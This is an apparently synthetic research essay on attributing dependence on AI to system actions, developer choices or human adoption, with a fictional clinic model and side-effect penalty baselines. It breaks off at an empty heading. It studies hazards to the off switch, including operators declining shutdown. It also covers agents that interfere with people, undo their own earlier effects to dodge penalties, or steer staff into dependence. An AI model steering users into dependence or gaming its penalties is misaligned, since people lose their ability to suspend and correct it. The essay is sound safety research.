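# Attributing rising dependence on AI to the system's actions or to human adoption choices

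## Why a safety proof must say who caused the dependence

People and firms depend on an AI system when they would lose something substantial if it stopped. The dependence cost is how much they would lose by suspending or restricting the system at a given time. Power grids and card payments have dependence costs too, and nobody considers that alone a fault. With AI, dependence affects safety because shutting down or restricting a system is a last protection against its bad behavior, and people hesitate to use a protection that hurts them.

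One possible remedy is a rule that forbids an AI system from causing such dependence, but it is hard to determine what the system caused. A clinic may rely on a scheduling system because the system nudged its staff, because the vendor set a low price, because the manager liked the product, or because every rival clinic already had one. Usually several of these causes are present at once. Lawyers and economists can often work with a rough division among them, but researchers in one branch of AI safety want mathematical proofs, which require a precise division.

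### Guaranteed-safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) gave that branch its name and much of its vocabulary in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They object that testing finds failures but can't rule them out. ChatGPT was released after months of evaluation, and users found ways around its precautions within a day. They propose giving a system a quantitative guarantee, which requires three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world, including people. The safety specification is a formal statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves, or at least bounds, how well the system meets the specification, relative to the world model. Because the proof depends on that model, even a flawless proof is of little use if the model is poor.

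In the formal version, a policy is the system's rule for choosing actions based on its observations so far. The world model takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because for some questions nobody can defend a single probability. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model. For a rule about dependence, this number might be the probability that the dependence cost stays below a set limit for three years. The system passes if the verifier can show that the number is within a permitted range.

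The definition also requires the world model to cover all potential future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification, and to overestimate them conservatively where feasible. So if a specification mentions dependence, the model must include customers, along with their habits, contracts and fallback plans. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and interpretable. They propose a nondeterministic model instead, which contains a set of ways each person might behave, and the verifier must check the specification against all of them. This seems sensible for a ceiling on total dependence, since a proof that holds for the keenest customers in the set also holds for less keen ones. It helps less with causes, because the model lists what clinics might do but not why they do it.

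Errors in the world model also accumulate. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification proved over n steps should hold in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With monthly steps and an ε of 1 per cent, this lower bound falls to about 70 per cent over three years. An error rate of 1 per cent a month would be good for a model of a market.

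This work is still at the research stage. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists verifiable models of how AI systems affect their environment as a research direction, but says they remain hard to build. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency funds such work. Its programme director wrote in May 2026 that timely international consensus on deploying powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers" had become less likely, and that the programme's applications would start with cybersecurity. Healthcare delivery is on the longer list of possible domains. Even so, in *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann gives an example of a specification that is very close to the present problem. It caps how likely harm may be, measured against what would have happened had the system done nothing.

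Dalrymple and colleagues encounter the same need in their first illustration, a rule that an AI system never take an action that may plausibly cause harm to a human. They note that the rule becomes a well-defined specification only with formal definitions of harm and causation. Theoretical proposals exist for both, though neither is easy to formalise in general. A rule about dependence instead of harm would still need a definition of causation. To claim that a system caused some dependence is to claim that there would have been less of it otherwise, which requires specifying a comparison world, usually called the baseline. The baseline could be the world as it stood at deployment, the world in which the system had done nothing since then, or the world in which it had withheld only its latest action. In most versions, the attributed dependence is the actual level of dependence minus the level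 under the baseline.

### How dependence weakens a safety rule

Guaranteed-safe designs need a usable off switch as much as any others. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that operators watch a deployed system for signs that its world model is inaccurate, and disable the system if such signs appear. They also describe deploying a system for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. They note that nobody can safely disable the controller of a moving car, so they call for a trustworthy backup that can bring the whole system to a safe state. A car can reach one by pulling over, but a hospital group that has let its booking staff go has no comparable option, at least until it hires again.

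The same paper observes that any costly safety measure gives people an incentive to disregard it. It is discussing the cost of testing and verification, but the point applies equally to shutting a system down. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) reach the same point in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, using a hazard analysis method from safety-critical industries. The method treats an organisation and its equipment as a controller and a controlled process, and looks for ways control can fail. In one of their scenarios, which requires no technical fault, the people in charge recognise that they should take the system offline or restrict it, but decline to. Revenue or essential services may depend on the system, powerful investors may object, or the decision-makers may have staked their reputations on the project and find it hard to admit a problem.

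A recent case suggests how long it can take to replace an AI system that people depend on. In March 2026 the US Department of Defense declared the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after a dispute over limits that the company wanted on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that the military had six months to phase out Claude, Anthropic's model, which by then had spread widely through its platforms. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* estimated that swapping one model for another would take minutes, but that retraining people who had learned to rely on it would take much longer. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reported that some users were stalling and that recertifying systems could take months. Users in Capacity's *Replacing Claude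 could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026) gave the longest estimate, 18 months, which is three times the official deadline.

These figures may be too high because they come from the first weeks after the order, and partly from people who liked the product. The order also wasn't a response to a malfunction. But retraining and recertification cost about the same whatever the reason for removal, and a department that found a dangerous fault in the model would have had less time to pay for them.

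Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat accumulated dependence as one possible route to gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence over events. They add that delegation alone does not establish disempowerment, because people may still have effective decision rights, ways to replace the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

### Four sources of dependence

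Several parties contributed to the Pentagon's reliance on Claude. One IT contractor told Air Force Times that the department's career IT people "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". Anthropic had won a $200 million defence contract in July 2025, and Claude became the first AI model approved to run on classified networks, as Capacity reported. An investigator could list these human decisions before asking whether Claude's own actions had increased the reliance.

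System actions are what an AI system does, as opposed to what its developer or users decide. For example, a scheduling system might suggest at every opportunity that staff hand it another task. AI companies already have plain-language rules about this sort of conduct. *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, an essay on how the companies handle vulnerable users, quotes an update to OpenAI's guide for its models, which tells them to avoid patterns that could encourage isolation or emotional reliance. It also quotes a rule that Claude should be careful "to not allow the user to develop" dependence on it. The rules differ on whether the system must have encouraged the reliance. OpenAI's rule is about conduct that encourages it, but Claude would break its rule, read literally, even if a user grew dependent without any encouragement. OpenAI also announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive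 conversations* that it has made emotional reliance part of its baseline safety testing for future models.

Developer choices are decisions by the people who build or sell the system, such as its price, default settings or data format. Stored memory is one example, because a person who has used one assistant for years would have to teach a new one everything again. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) proposes, on theoretical grounds and without measurements, that this makes switching harder, while data portability and common standards make it easier. Developer choices can also be hard to separate from system actions. If a vendor trains its scheduler to steer staff, the training is a developer choice and the steering is a system action, but both are part of the same chain of events.

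An adoption choice is a decision by a user or firm to start, extend or continue using the system. Such choices can create dependence without anyone pushing for it. Companies and public bodies may fit their development processes, knowledge bases, tests and skills to a particular AI model for convenience. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) calls the result software production lock-in. The organisation then depends on the model to make its software, in addition to any dependence on the finished software or the machines that run it.

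Background market change covers shifts that no single user or system controls. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), an analysis of AI supply chains, describes how the development of large models has concentrated in a few companies, leaving their customers with fewer alternatives and less room to negotiate. Competition among those customers also increases dependence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a scenario in which firms that refuse to rely on AI fall behind those that do, each gain in efficiency deepens the reliance, and a series of small, apparently sensible decisions makes shutting the AI off more disruptive. This is only a scenario, but it exposes a gap in any rule that covers system actions alone. No AI system in it seizes anything or needs to do more than its job, so every system could obey the rule while dependence kept rising.

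### Causal models, interventions and counterfactuals

The four sources reinforce one another. A low price wins customers, their rivals adopt the system too, and the system can then influence more staff. To separate the contributions, an analyst needs a model of what affects what. The standard choice is a structural causal model, which consists of variables, an equation for each variable that the model explains, and a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. Exogenous variables, which could include a nursing shortage, take their values from outside the model. Each of the other variables has an equation that determines its value from its direct causes. The arrows may not form a loop, but the model can still represent reliance that leads to adoption and then to more reliance if the analyst dates the variables, so that reliance this year affects reliance next year.

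In an intervention, the analyst replaces one variable's equation with a chosen value and leaves every other equation unchanged. The variables that influence it keep their values, and the model recomputes the variables it influences. If busy clinics tend both to use a scheduling system heavily and to find it hard to do without, comparing heavy users with light users mixes the effect of use with the effect of being busy. An intervention avoids this by changing the use while leaving the clinic as busy as it was.

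A counterfactual applies the same operation to something that has already happened. The analyst keeps the outside factors as they actually were, including the nursing shortage, changes one thing, and works out what would have followed. Dalrymple and colleagues use this idea in an appendix to give a working definition of cause, though they warn that the full definition is more complicated. Event A, rather than alternative B, causes outcome X, rather than Y, if Y would have followed had B happened. Because the definition always includes an alternative, the claim "the steering caused the dependence" is incomplete until someone specifies what the system would have done instead of steering.

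To define harm, Dalrymple and colleagues add a second point of reference, a default utility that represents what is normal or expected in the situation. Every outcome gets a utility between 0 and 1. An event causes harm if the actual outcome is worse than the default and some alternative event would have led to a better outcome. They offer this definition as a starting point and admit that it would be hard to include in a complex world model. Whoever builds the model chooses both the alternative and the default.

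### The clinic example

A small example shows what those choices have to settle. A group of clinics uses an AI system to schedule appointments and staff. Let d be the dependence cost, here the cost in millions of pounds of suspending the system for a month. The example is fictional, and so are all its numbers. Each year d changes by the rule

new d = 0.8d + h + a, with h = 1 + 0.1d and a = 0.5.

The first term removes a fifth of the existing cost each year, as might happen when clinics refresh their manual procedures. The term h is the amount added when clinics adopt the system for more of their work. It grows with d because clinics that already rely on the system find it easier to extend. Prices and competition affect d only through h. The term a is the amount added by the system's own conduct, such as steering staff to hand it more tasks. The clinics start at d = 2.

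| Year | Carried over (0.8d) | Adoption (h) | System's conduct (a) | d at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.600 | 1.200 | 0.500 | 3.300 |
| 2 | 2.640 | 1.330 | 0.500 | 4.470 |
| 3 | 3.576 | 1.447 | 0.500 | 5.523 |

If we intervene on the first year by setting a to 0 and leaving everything else unchanged, d ends the year at 2.8 instead of 3.3. So steering, rather than not steering, caused a cost of 3.3 rather than 2.8. Whether it also caused harm, on the definition above, depends on the default, which here is the normal cost for clinics of this kind. If that cost is 3, the actual outcome is worse than normal and the steering did harm. If it is 3.5, the steering did no harm, although it added the same half a million pounds.

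The second year's increase is harder to attribute. Adoption adds 1.33 that year, all through the clinics' own decisions. But if the system had not steered anyone in the first year, d would have been 2.8 when the clinics made those decisions, and adoption would have added 1.28. The remaining 0.05, or £50,000, results from the clinics' free choices but would not exist without the system's earlier conduct. The equations determine its size, but not whether to attribute it to the system or to the clinics.

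## What the cost of suspending a system consists of

In the clinic example, d was a single number, the cost in millions of pounds of suspending the scheduling system for a month. Anyone measuring d in real clinics would have to state what the suspension covers and which situations to compare.

### Definition

A suspension has a scope, a length and a notice period, and each affects the cost. Clinics that lose their scheduler without warning on a Monday morning will miss appointments that a month's notice would have saved. Once the analyst has fixed these details, the dependence cost at a given time is the difference between two possible futures from that time onwards. In one the system keeps running, and in the other the operator suspends it. Let On and Off be what those futures are worth to the people and firms concerned, in the same units and over the same period. Then

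dependence cost = On − Off.

The period should extend beyond the suspension itself, because some losses may continue after access returns.

Use, reliance and attachment are all related to the dependence cost but differ from it. Use is how much people operate a system. A clinic might schedule every appointment with a program that it could replace in an afternoon, yet be in serious trouble without another program that it uses only twice a year, for emergency rotas. Reliance means leaving work or decisions to the system, which is easy to reverse as long as staff can still take the work back. Attachment is a feeling, and distress at losing a system counts towards the dependence cost, but people can also be fond of things they could easily replace.

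Benefit is harder to separate, because it is part of the dependence cost. Measuring it requires a third situation, in which the same people had never used the system. If Never is what that situation would be worth over the same period, then

benefit = On − Never, and

impairment = Never − Off.

The two add up to the dependence cost. Impairment is how much worse off a suspension leaves people than they would be if they had never used the system. A clinic might be impaired because its receptionists have forgotten how to balance a rota by hand, because it has closed its telephone booking line, or because no other program can read its appointment histories. Impairment also includes the disruption of switching over, since a clinic that had never used the system would not have to switch. Impairment can be negative if people learned something from the system that they keep when it stops.

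### Two clinics with the same cost

Suppose two private clinics use the same scheduler. The figures are fictional and show each clinic's monthly profit in thousands of pounds.

| | Never used it | With the system | During a suspension | Dependence cost | Benefit | Impairment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 100 | 140 | 110 | 30 | 40 | −10 |
| Clinic B | 100 | 120 | 90 | 30 | 20 | 10 |

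Staff at clinic A studied the system's rotas and now write better ones themselves. Clinic B dismissed its booking clerk. Suspending the system would cost each clinic £30,000 a month, so their managers have the same financial reason to resist a suspension. But during a suspension, clinic A would still earn more than if it had never bought the system, while clinic B would earn less. An inspector who saw only the clinics' accounts with the system and during a suspension could not detect this difference.

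The split also depends on what other clinics do. If all the local rivals adopted the scheduler and took patients from any clinic without it, a clinic that had never used it might earn only 80. Clinic B's dependence cost would still be 30, but its benefit would be 40 and its impairment −10, the same as clinic A's in the table, although nothing inside clinic B had changed.

### Italy's ChatGPT ban

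Most research on AI at work measures gains while people have the tool. *AI and jobs* (Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviewed this work and found productivity gains of 20 to 60 per cent in controlled trials and 15 to 30 per cent in field experiments, with generally lower figures from natural experiments. A trial that lasts an afternoon is too short for people to lose skills or for organisations to close departments, so Off and Never are nearly equal and the gain is also the dependence cost. After longer use the two can differ, and researchers can observe Off only if someone takes the system away.

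On 31 March 2023, OpenAI cut off ChatGPT for users in Italy because of the data protection authority's privacy concerns. It restored access four weeks later. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) used the ban to study software developers' productivity, measured as a count of new projects, code updates and proposed changes. The data cover 16 weeks of public activity by 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The study's method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in France and Portugal, which kept access, from the change in Italy over the same weeks.

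Productivity among GitHub developers in Italy fell by 6.4 per cent during the country's ban on ChatGPT. It fell by 15.2 per cent among novices, the quarter of users who had joined GitHub most recently. The estimated fall was 5 per cent for intermediate users, which could be chance, and close to zero for advanced users. Bonabi and colleagues could not see who actually used ChatGPT, so these figures average over users and non-users, and the fall was probably larger among people who used it.

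Novices were still 8.5 per cent down in the four weeks after access returned, though this estimate is significant only at the lenient 10 per cent level. If it is right, more than a third of their total loss over the eight weeks came after the ban ended. Bonabi and colleagues suggest that novices may have relied on the tool too heavily. But ChatGPT was only four months old when the ban began, which left little time for skills to fade, and lost momentum on projects could also explain the loss. The comparison can't show which explanation is right because the French and Portuguese developers had ChatGPT too. It measures On minus Off and doesn't include a group that had never used the tool.

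*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), another study of the same ban, found nearly the opposite for beginners. It compared over 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the ban and the four after it. Less experienced Italians became about 10 per cent more likely to produce something on the first two working days without ChatGPT, and the quality of their output rose, so on this measure the ban benefited them. Experienced users did slightly less routine work, such as resolving reported problems. One explanation for the beginners' gain is that they had been spending time on answers they could not recognise as faulty.

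An earlier version of the same research, Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reported a more dramatic result. Among just over 8,000 professional users, output fell by around half for two working days and then recovered, and the use of tools for getting around the block rose markedly. The 2024 paper supersedes that version, and such a large change between drafts is a reason to treat estimates from a few days of data with caution.

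Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days is too short to judge software work, which moves through cycles of design, testing and feedback. That can't be the whole explanation, because they estimate that output across all users had already fallen 7.9 per cent in the first week. The studies also use different control countries and different measures. Kreitmeir and Raschky recorded whether a user did anything productive on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues measured how much users did. On present evidence, the overall loss was probably modest, and its size for beginners is uncertain.

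The studies even differ on what developers could use instead. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that the rival chatbots Claude and Bard were still accessible, whereas Bonabi and colleagues write that neither had launched in Europe. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, remained available. Bonabi and colleagues tested whether people switched to it by comparing projects in programming languages that Copilot fully supported with projects in languages it did not. Productivity fell by 5.2 per cent in the first group and 8.5 per cent in the second. They treat these falls as similar, and statistically they are, but a smaller fall in the first group is what some switching would produce. Switching matters for the definition because the value of Off includes whatever people use instead.

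### The June 2026 withdrawal

A more recent withdrawal involved much stronger models. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic took offline its most advanced models at the time, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to comply with a US directive against their use by foreign nationals, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). In a 30 June post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the company announced that the government had lifted the controls and that access would start returning the next day.

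No widely known study measures what users lost during those weeks, but the losses were probably small for most of them. GitHub (2026) had added Fable 5 to Copilot only three days before the withdrawal, and Anthropic's other models kept working there. Firms had too little time to reorganise around the model, and users could select a close substitute from a menu. The episode is therefore a poor guide to the losses from suspending a system that firms had used for years, or from suspending all such systems at once.

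### Performance without the system

Outages are a smaller version of the same experiment. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) cites a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues of call-centre workers who had an AI assistant. When the assistant went down, workers who had used it still handled chats faster than before they first had it. That suggests negative impairment, at least in speed, as at clinic A. But people also get faster with practice, so isolating impairment requires a comparison with equally experienced workers who never had the assistant.

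Randomised experiments can provide that comparison, because the control group stands in for people who never used the system. Yao summarises several. High-school students who practised mathematics with a standard ChatGPT interface got practice grades 48 per cent higher than the control group's, but scored 17 per cent lower in an exam without AI. An AI tutor that gave hints avoided the loss. In a three-month experiment with patent lawyers, senior lawyers who had used AI later outperformed the control group on a task without it. Junior lawyers who had used AI did no better than the control group on average, but more of them did either very well or badly. The researchers concluded that AI had sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. An average impairment of zero can therefore include cases like both clinic A and clinic B.

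Yao's own study shows why assisted work is a poor guide to impairment. It followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, and inferred AI use from signs such as more problems solved at the first attempt. Among users who had not reached elite contests that ban AI, those with stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly. Among recent entrants who had reached the main university contest, a shift towards practice with these signs was associated with somewhat better team scores, though the result is statistically borderline. These are correlations with inferred AI use, but they fit the idea that two programmers can submit equally good assisted work while only one is learning.

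### Endoscopists after routine AI assistance

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI tools highlight suspicious spots on the screen. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. The study compared 795 colonoscopies in the three months before with 648 in the three months after, all performed without AI by the same 19 experienced doctors. They found an adenoma in 28.4 per cent of the colonoscopies before the tool was introduced and 22.4 per cent of those after.

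If the earlier rate is used as an estimate of Never, the fall of 6 percentage points is an impairment. But the doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI, and the patients differed somewhat between the two periods. Zhou adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can affect how much they find. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) noted that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the tool was introduced, so heavier workloads might explain the fall. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation as a possible cause. Its search found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling.

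Later results are more reassuring. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. This design comes close to measuring all three quantities in the definition. Inexperienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 31.9 per cent of procedures before AI, 39.5 per cent with it and 36.3 per cent afterwards. At face value, these rates imply a benefit of 7.6 points, a dependence cost of 3.2 and an impairment of −4.4. But the apparent lasting gain almost disappeared when the researchers adjusted for which doctor performed each procedure. The three inexperienced doctors with the lowest initial detection rates each did 25 or fewer procedures after AI was removed, which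 raised the group's average.

Experienced doctors showed no significant change in any phase. The uncertainty range for their before-and-after comparison excludes a fall as large as the central Polish estimate, though the two studies counted different kinds of growth. A Japanese study of 4,712 patients at one hospital, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), also found that detection without AI did not decline over time. Overall, the evidence for deskilling in colonoscopy is weak. These studies all concern a tool that assists with one part of a procedure doctors still perform themselves, so they can't show what happens when a system takes over the whole task.

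### Scales that measure something else

It would be much easier to ask people how dependent they are. Psychologists have published several questionnaires for this, many of them based on clinical ideas of addiction. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, gave items from such scales to 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. They also asked participants directly whether they felt dependent, and 74 agreed. Yet on average those 74 disagreed with the scales' items. Their median answer to the statement that they could not bear to lose access was the lowest possible, the same as for the other participants.

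Instead, they described turning to chatbots constantly to save time, and handing over learning, decisions and emotional matters. Many felt that their abilities were weakening. One programmer reported losing coding skill after moving from writing code to reviewing it. If the programmer is right, that would be an impairment, and a questionnaire about craving and distress could easily miss it. The 74 used chatbots several times a day and the rest several times a week, but their sessions did not differ significantly in length.

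Nobody took the chatbots away, so neither the scale scores nor the young adults' own judgements were checked against what they would lose in a suspension. The mismatch therefore doesn't show that the young adults were right and the scales wrong. People may overestimate the loss because they have not tried to manage without chatbots, or underestimate it because they have not noticed what they have forgotten.

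### Which variable the world model should use

Usage would be the easiest variable to include in a world model because vendors already record it, but the emergency-rota program shows how misleading it can be. Questionnaire scores are even worse on this evidence. The dependence cost itself is the natural choice for a rule that protects the off switch, because people deciding whether to suspend a system face the whole cost.

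However, a ceiling on that cost would limit how useful the system may be, because the dependence cost equals the benefit when impairment is zero. A vendor could then comply by making the product worse. A ceiling on impairment alone avoids this problem, but it would permit a system so valuable that nobody would agree to switch it off, and safety depends on people being willing to do so.

The two parts also change differently over time. If a cheap, equally good rival appeared tomorrow and records were easy to move, most of clinic B's benefit from its particular scheduler would disappear, but the clinic would still need months to hire and train a new booking clerk to work without any such system. A model that tracks only d cannot represent this difference or convert the cost of a month's suspension into the cost of a day's. A better model would track the conditions that produce the cost, such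 as how many staff can still schedule by hand, which alternatives are working, and whether records can be moved. It could then calculate On, Off and Never for each kind of suspension that the specification covers.

Of the three values, Never is the hardest to check. Clinics can read On from their ordinary accounts. They could estimate Off by running without the system for one day a month, although these drills would also help maintain manual skills and so reduce the cost being measured. Nobody can observe Never once a clinic has adopted the system, so analysts have to estimate it from similar clinics that did not adopt it. Because the split between benefit and impairment depends on Never, it will usually be less certain than their sum.

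The model also has to treat different groups of people separately. In Italy, an average fall of 6.4 per cent combined a large loss among novices with almost none among advanced developers. Similarly, a group of clinics could stay under a limit on average cost even if one of them were unable to open.

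## Starting state, inaction and stepwise inaction as baselines

At the end of year three, suspending the clinics' scheduling system would cost £5.523 million. To work out how much of that to attribute to the system, an analyst subtracts what the cost would have been in a comparison world, called the baseline. In this example, the largest of three plausible answers is seven times the smallest.

All three baselines come from research on side effects, which are changes an AI system makes to its surroundings that its task doesn't require, such as a robot breaking a vase while crossing a room. The researchers weren't studying dependence on AI, but they also had to separate what a system caused from what would have happened anyway, and the failures they found also apply to dependence.

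### The penalty and the baselines

In reinforcement learning, a program known as an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Designers can usually reward the task itself, but they can't list everything the agent should leave alone. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, put the common remedy in a general form. At each step, the agent receives

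reward = r − β × D(s, s′).

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the actual state of the world after the agent's action, and s′ is the baseline state. D measures the deviation between the two states, and the weight β sets how much it counts against the reward. With a suitable β, an agent will still break eggs to make an omelette, because the task is impossible otherwise, but it will walk around a vase if the detour is short. A safety specification would more likely limit D than trade it against a reward, but it would still need a baseline state.

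Let s₀ be the state at deployment and sₜ the state t steps later. Let N(s) be the state that follows s if the system takes the null action, which is whatever the model counts as doing nothing. The baselines are then:

- starting state: s′ₜ = s₀
- inaction: s′ₜ = Nᵗ(s₀), which means applying N to s₀ t times, as if the system had done nothing since deployment
- stepwise inaction: s′ₜ = N(sₜ₋₁)

The stepwise inaction baseline keeps the actual history up to the previous step and replaces only the system's last action with the null action.

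### The clinics in year three

Suppose the null action means that the system keeps serving the clinics but does not push them to hand it more tasks. The system's own contribution a is then 0, so the yearly rule becomes N(d) = 0.8d + (1 + 0.1d) = 0.9d + 1. Defining the null action differently would change the results. The deviation D is the actual cost minus the baseline cost, in millions of pounds.

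| Baseline | Calculation | Baseline cost | Charge in year three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | cost at deployment | 2.000 | 3.523 |
| Inaction | 2 → 2.8 → 3.52 → 4.168 | 4.168 | 1.355 |
| Stepwise inaction | 0.9 × 4.47 + 1 | 5.023 | 0.500 |

The starting-state charge is the largest because it includes all growth since deployment, whoever caused it. Clinics would have added 2.168 of the 3.523 without any push. The other 1.355 is the inaction charge, which is what remains of three yearly pushes. Each push adds 0.5, and its effect then shrinks by a tenth a year, leaving 0.405 from the first year, 0.45 from the second and 0.5 from the third. The stepwise charge covers only the third push. It takes the cost of 4.47 at the start of that year as given, although 0.95 of that came from earlier pushes.

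The baselines also determine how to attribute the £50,000 left over from year two of the original example. Clinics chose to add this amount, but would not have done so without the first year's steering. The inaction baseline assigns it to the system, while the stepwise baseline assigns it to no one.

These baselines are reference points for measuring impact, not standards for judging performance. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes this point about the side-effects literature in general. A cost of 4.168 might be dangerously high for these clinics even if the system did not contribute to it.

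The inaction charges for the three years are 0.5, 0.95 and 1.355. Their sum, 2.805, counts the first year's push three times. The stepwise charges add up to 1.5, which ignores the fading of pushes. *All's Well That Ends Well* (2022) proposes a penalty whose total depends only on the agent's final impact. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, describe it as charging the agent at each step for the change in its deviation since the step before. Ignoring the discount on later steps, the charges for the clinics' system would be 0.5, 0.45 and 0.405, which add up to 1.355, the inaction charge for the third year. The drawback is that a system could make clinics highly dependent for two years and incur no total penalty if it undid the effect before the final assessment.

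### Interference

Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines in gridworlds, simple simulated worlds made of squares, combining each baseline with three measures of deviation. Unreachability is how hard it would be to get from the actual state back to the baseline state. Its weakness is that breaking one vase gets the same maximum penalty as breaking a hundred, since either makes the baseline state impossible to reach. Relative reachability avoids this by measuring how much harder each possible state has become to reach and averaging the results. Attainable utility measures how much the agent's best possible score on a set of other goals has changed. For every combination, the researchers tried eight values of the weight β and kept the best, so a badly chosen weight probably doesn't explain the failures.

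In the Sushi gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person. The agent earns its reward by reaching a goal square, which takes equally long whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both led the agent to take the sushi away, because once the person has eaten it, every state that contains the sushi is out of reach, and the penalty is the same as if the agent had destroyed it. An agent with no penalty left the sushi alone most of the time, so the penalty caused the interference. With the inaction and stepwise baselines, every measure gave near-optimal results, because the person eats the sushi in the comparison world too.

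Unreachability appeared to avoid the problem even with the starting-state baseline, but only because of a quirk of the gridworld. Krakovna explained on the podcast AXRP that this agent can't return to the starting state whatever it does. Its penalty is therefore constant and doesn't affect its behaviour.

Even if the system does nothing to promote itself, the dependence cost rises from 2 to 2.8 in the first year. To hold it at 2, the system would have to interfere, removing 0.8 a year by refusing new clinics, declining extra tasks or working badly enough to deter managers. The clinics wanted the system for their own reasons, and a rule against causing dependence would have led it to override their decisions.

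The starting-state baseline can also penalize a system too little. Suppose that d had been 12 at deployment and that, without any push from the system, clinics would have dropped old commitments faster than they took on new ones, so that d fell to 11.8 in a year. A system that pushed d up by 0.2 a year would keep it at 12 and receive no penalty, even though it was the only reason that dependence did not fall.

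*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives a formal test for whether an agent has an incentive to interfere. The test removes the task reward and leaves only the side-effects term. The agent has the incentive if it could then do better than by taking the null action throughout. The starting-state baseline fails this test because the clinics' system is penalized 0.8, 1.52 and 2.168 over the three years for taking the null action, but nothing for turning clinics away. Both inaction baselines pass because the null action incurs no penalty and no other behavior can do better.

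The same paper replaced the penalty with a reward for staying able to carry out possible future tasks, reasoning that side effects matter because people may later want to use the environment for something else. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) similarly argues that an agent that will learn its true objective only after a delay should keep its options open. In the first paper's Sushi gridworld, an agent given the exact version of the future-task reward interfered once per episode, but it never interfered when the reward excluded tasks that would have become impossible anyway. When a neural network estimated the reward, the agent interfered an average of 0.64 times per episode without this correction and 0.05 times with it. The first paper also proved that the corrected reward avoids interference whenever the environment contains no randomness.

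### Offsetting

The inaction baseline failed in a different gridworld, where a conveyor belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end. The agent receives a reward for taking the vase off the belt, and it should then stop. But in the comparison world the vase stayed on the belt and broke, so the agent keeps receiving a penalty for as long as the vase is intact, and it can end the penalty by putting the vase back. Five of the eight versions of the penalty that Krakovna and colleagues tried with this baseline led the agent to do so, and a sixth gave mixed results. The two that worked penalised only irreversible losses, and taking a vase off a belt is reversible. All eight worked with the stepwise baseline, because once the vase is off the belt, the next comparison starts with it there.

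The equivalent for dependence is a system that helps staff become independent and then makes them dependent again. Suppose the clinics pay the scheduler's vendor for a feature that teaches receptionists to balance a rota by hand, and it reduces the first year's cost from 2.8 to 1.8. If the penalty counts deviations in both directions, the system is penalized for reducing dependence by 1. It would be penalized another 0.9 the next year unless it took back the work that receptionists had learned to do.

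The obvious fix is to penalize only dependence above the baseline. The system then gains nothing by undoing the training, but it could still do so without penalty. In year two, the trained clinics would be at 2.62 and the inaction baseline at 3.52, so the system could steer staff hard enough to add 0.9 and not be penalized. Under the stepwise baseline, it would be penalized for the full 0.9. A regulator who cares only about the level of dependence might still accept this fix, but one who wants to stop the steering itself should not.

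Reducing dependence late can also do damage. Naiff and Goel note that undoing a change made long ago may cause severe harm, because people have since made decisions based on it. A clinic that moved its booking clerks into patient care two years ago would be harmed if the system suddenly handed back the rotas to reduce its own penalty. Naiff and Goel object less to short-term offsetting, and would want a robot to close a door it had opened to get the groceries.

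### The off switch

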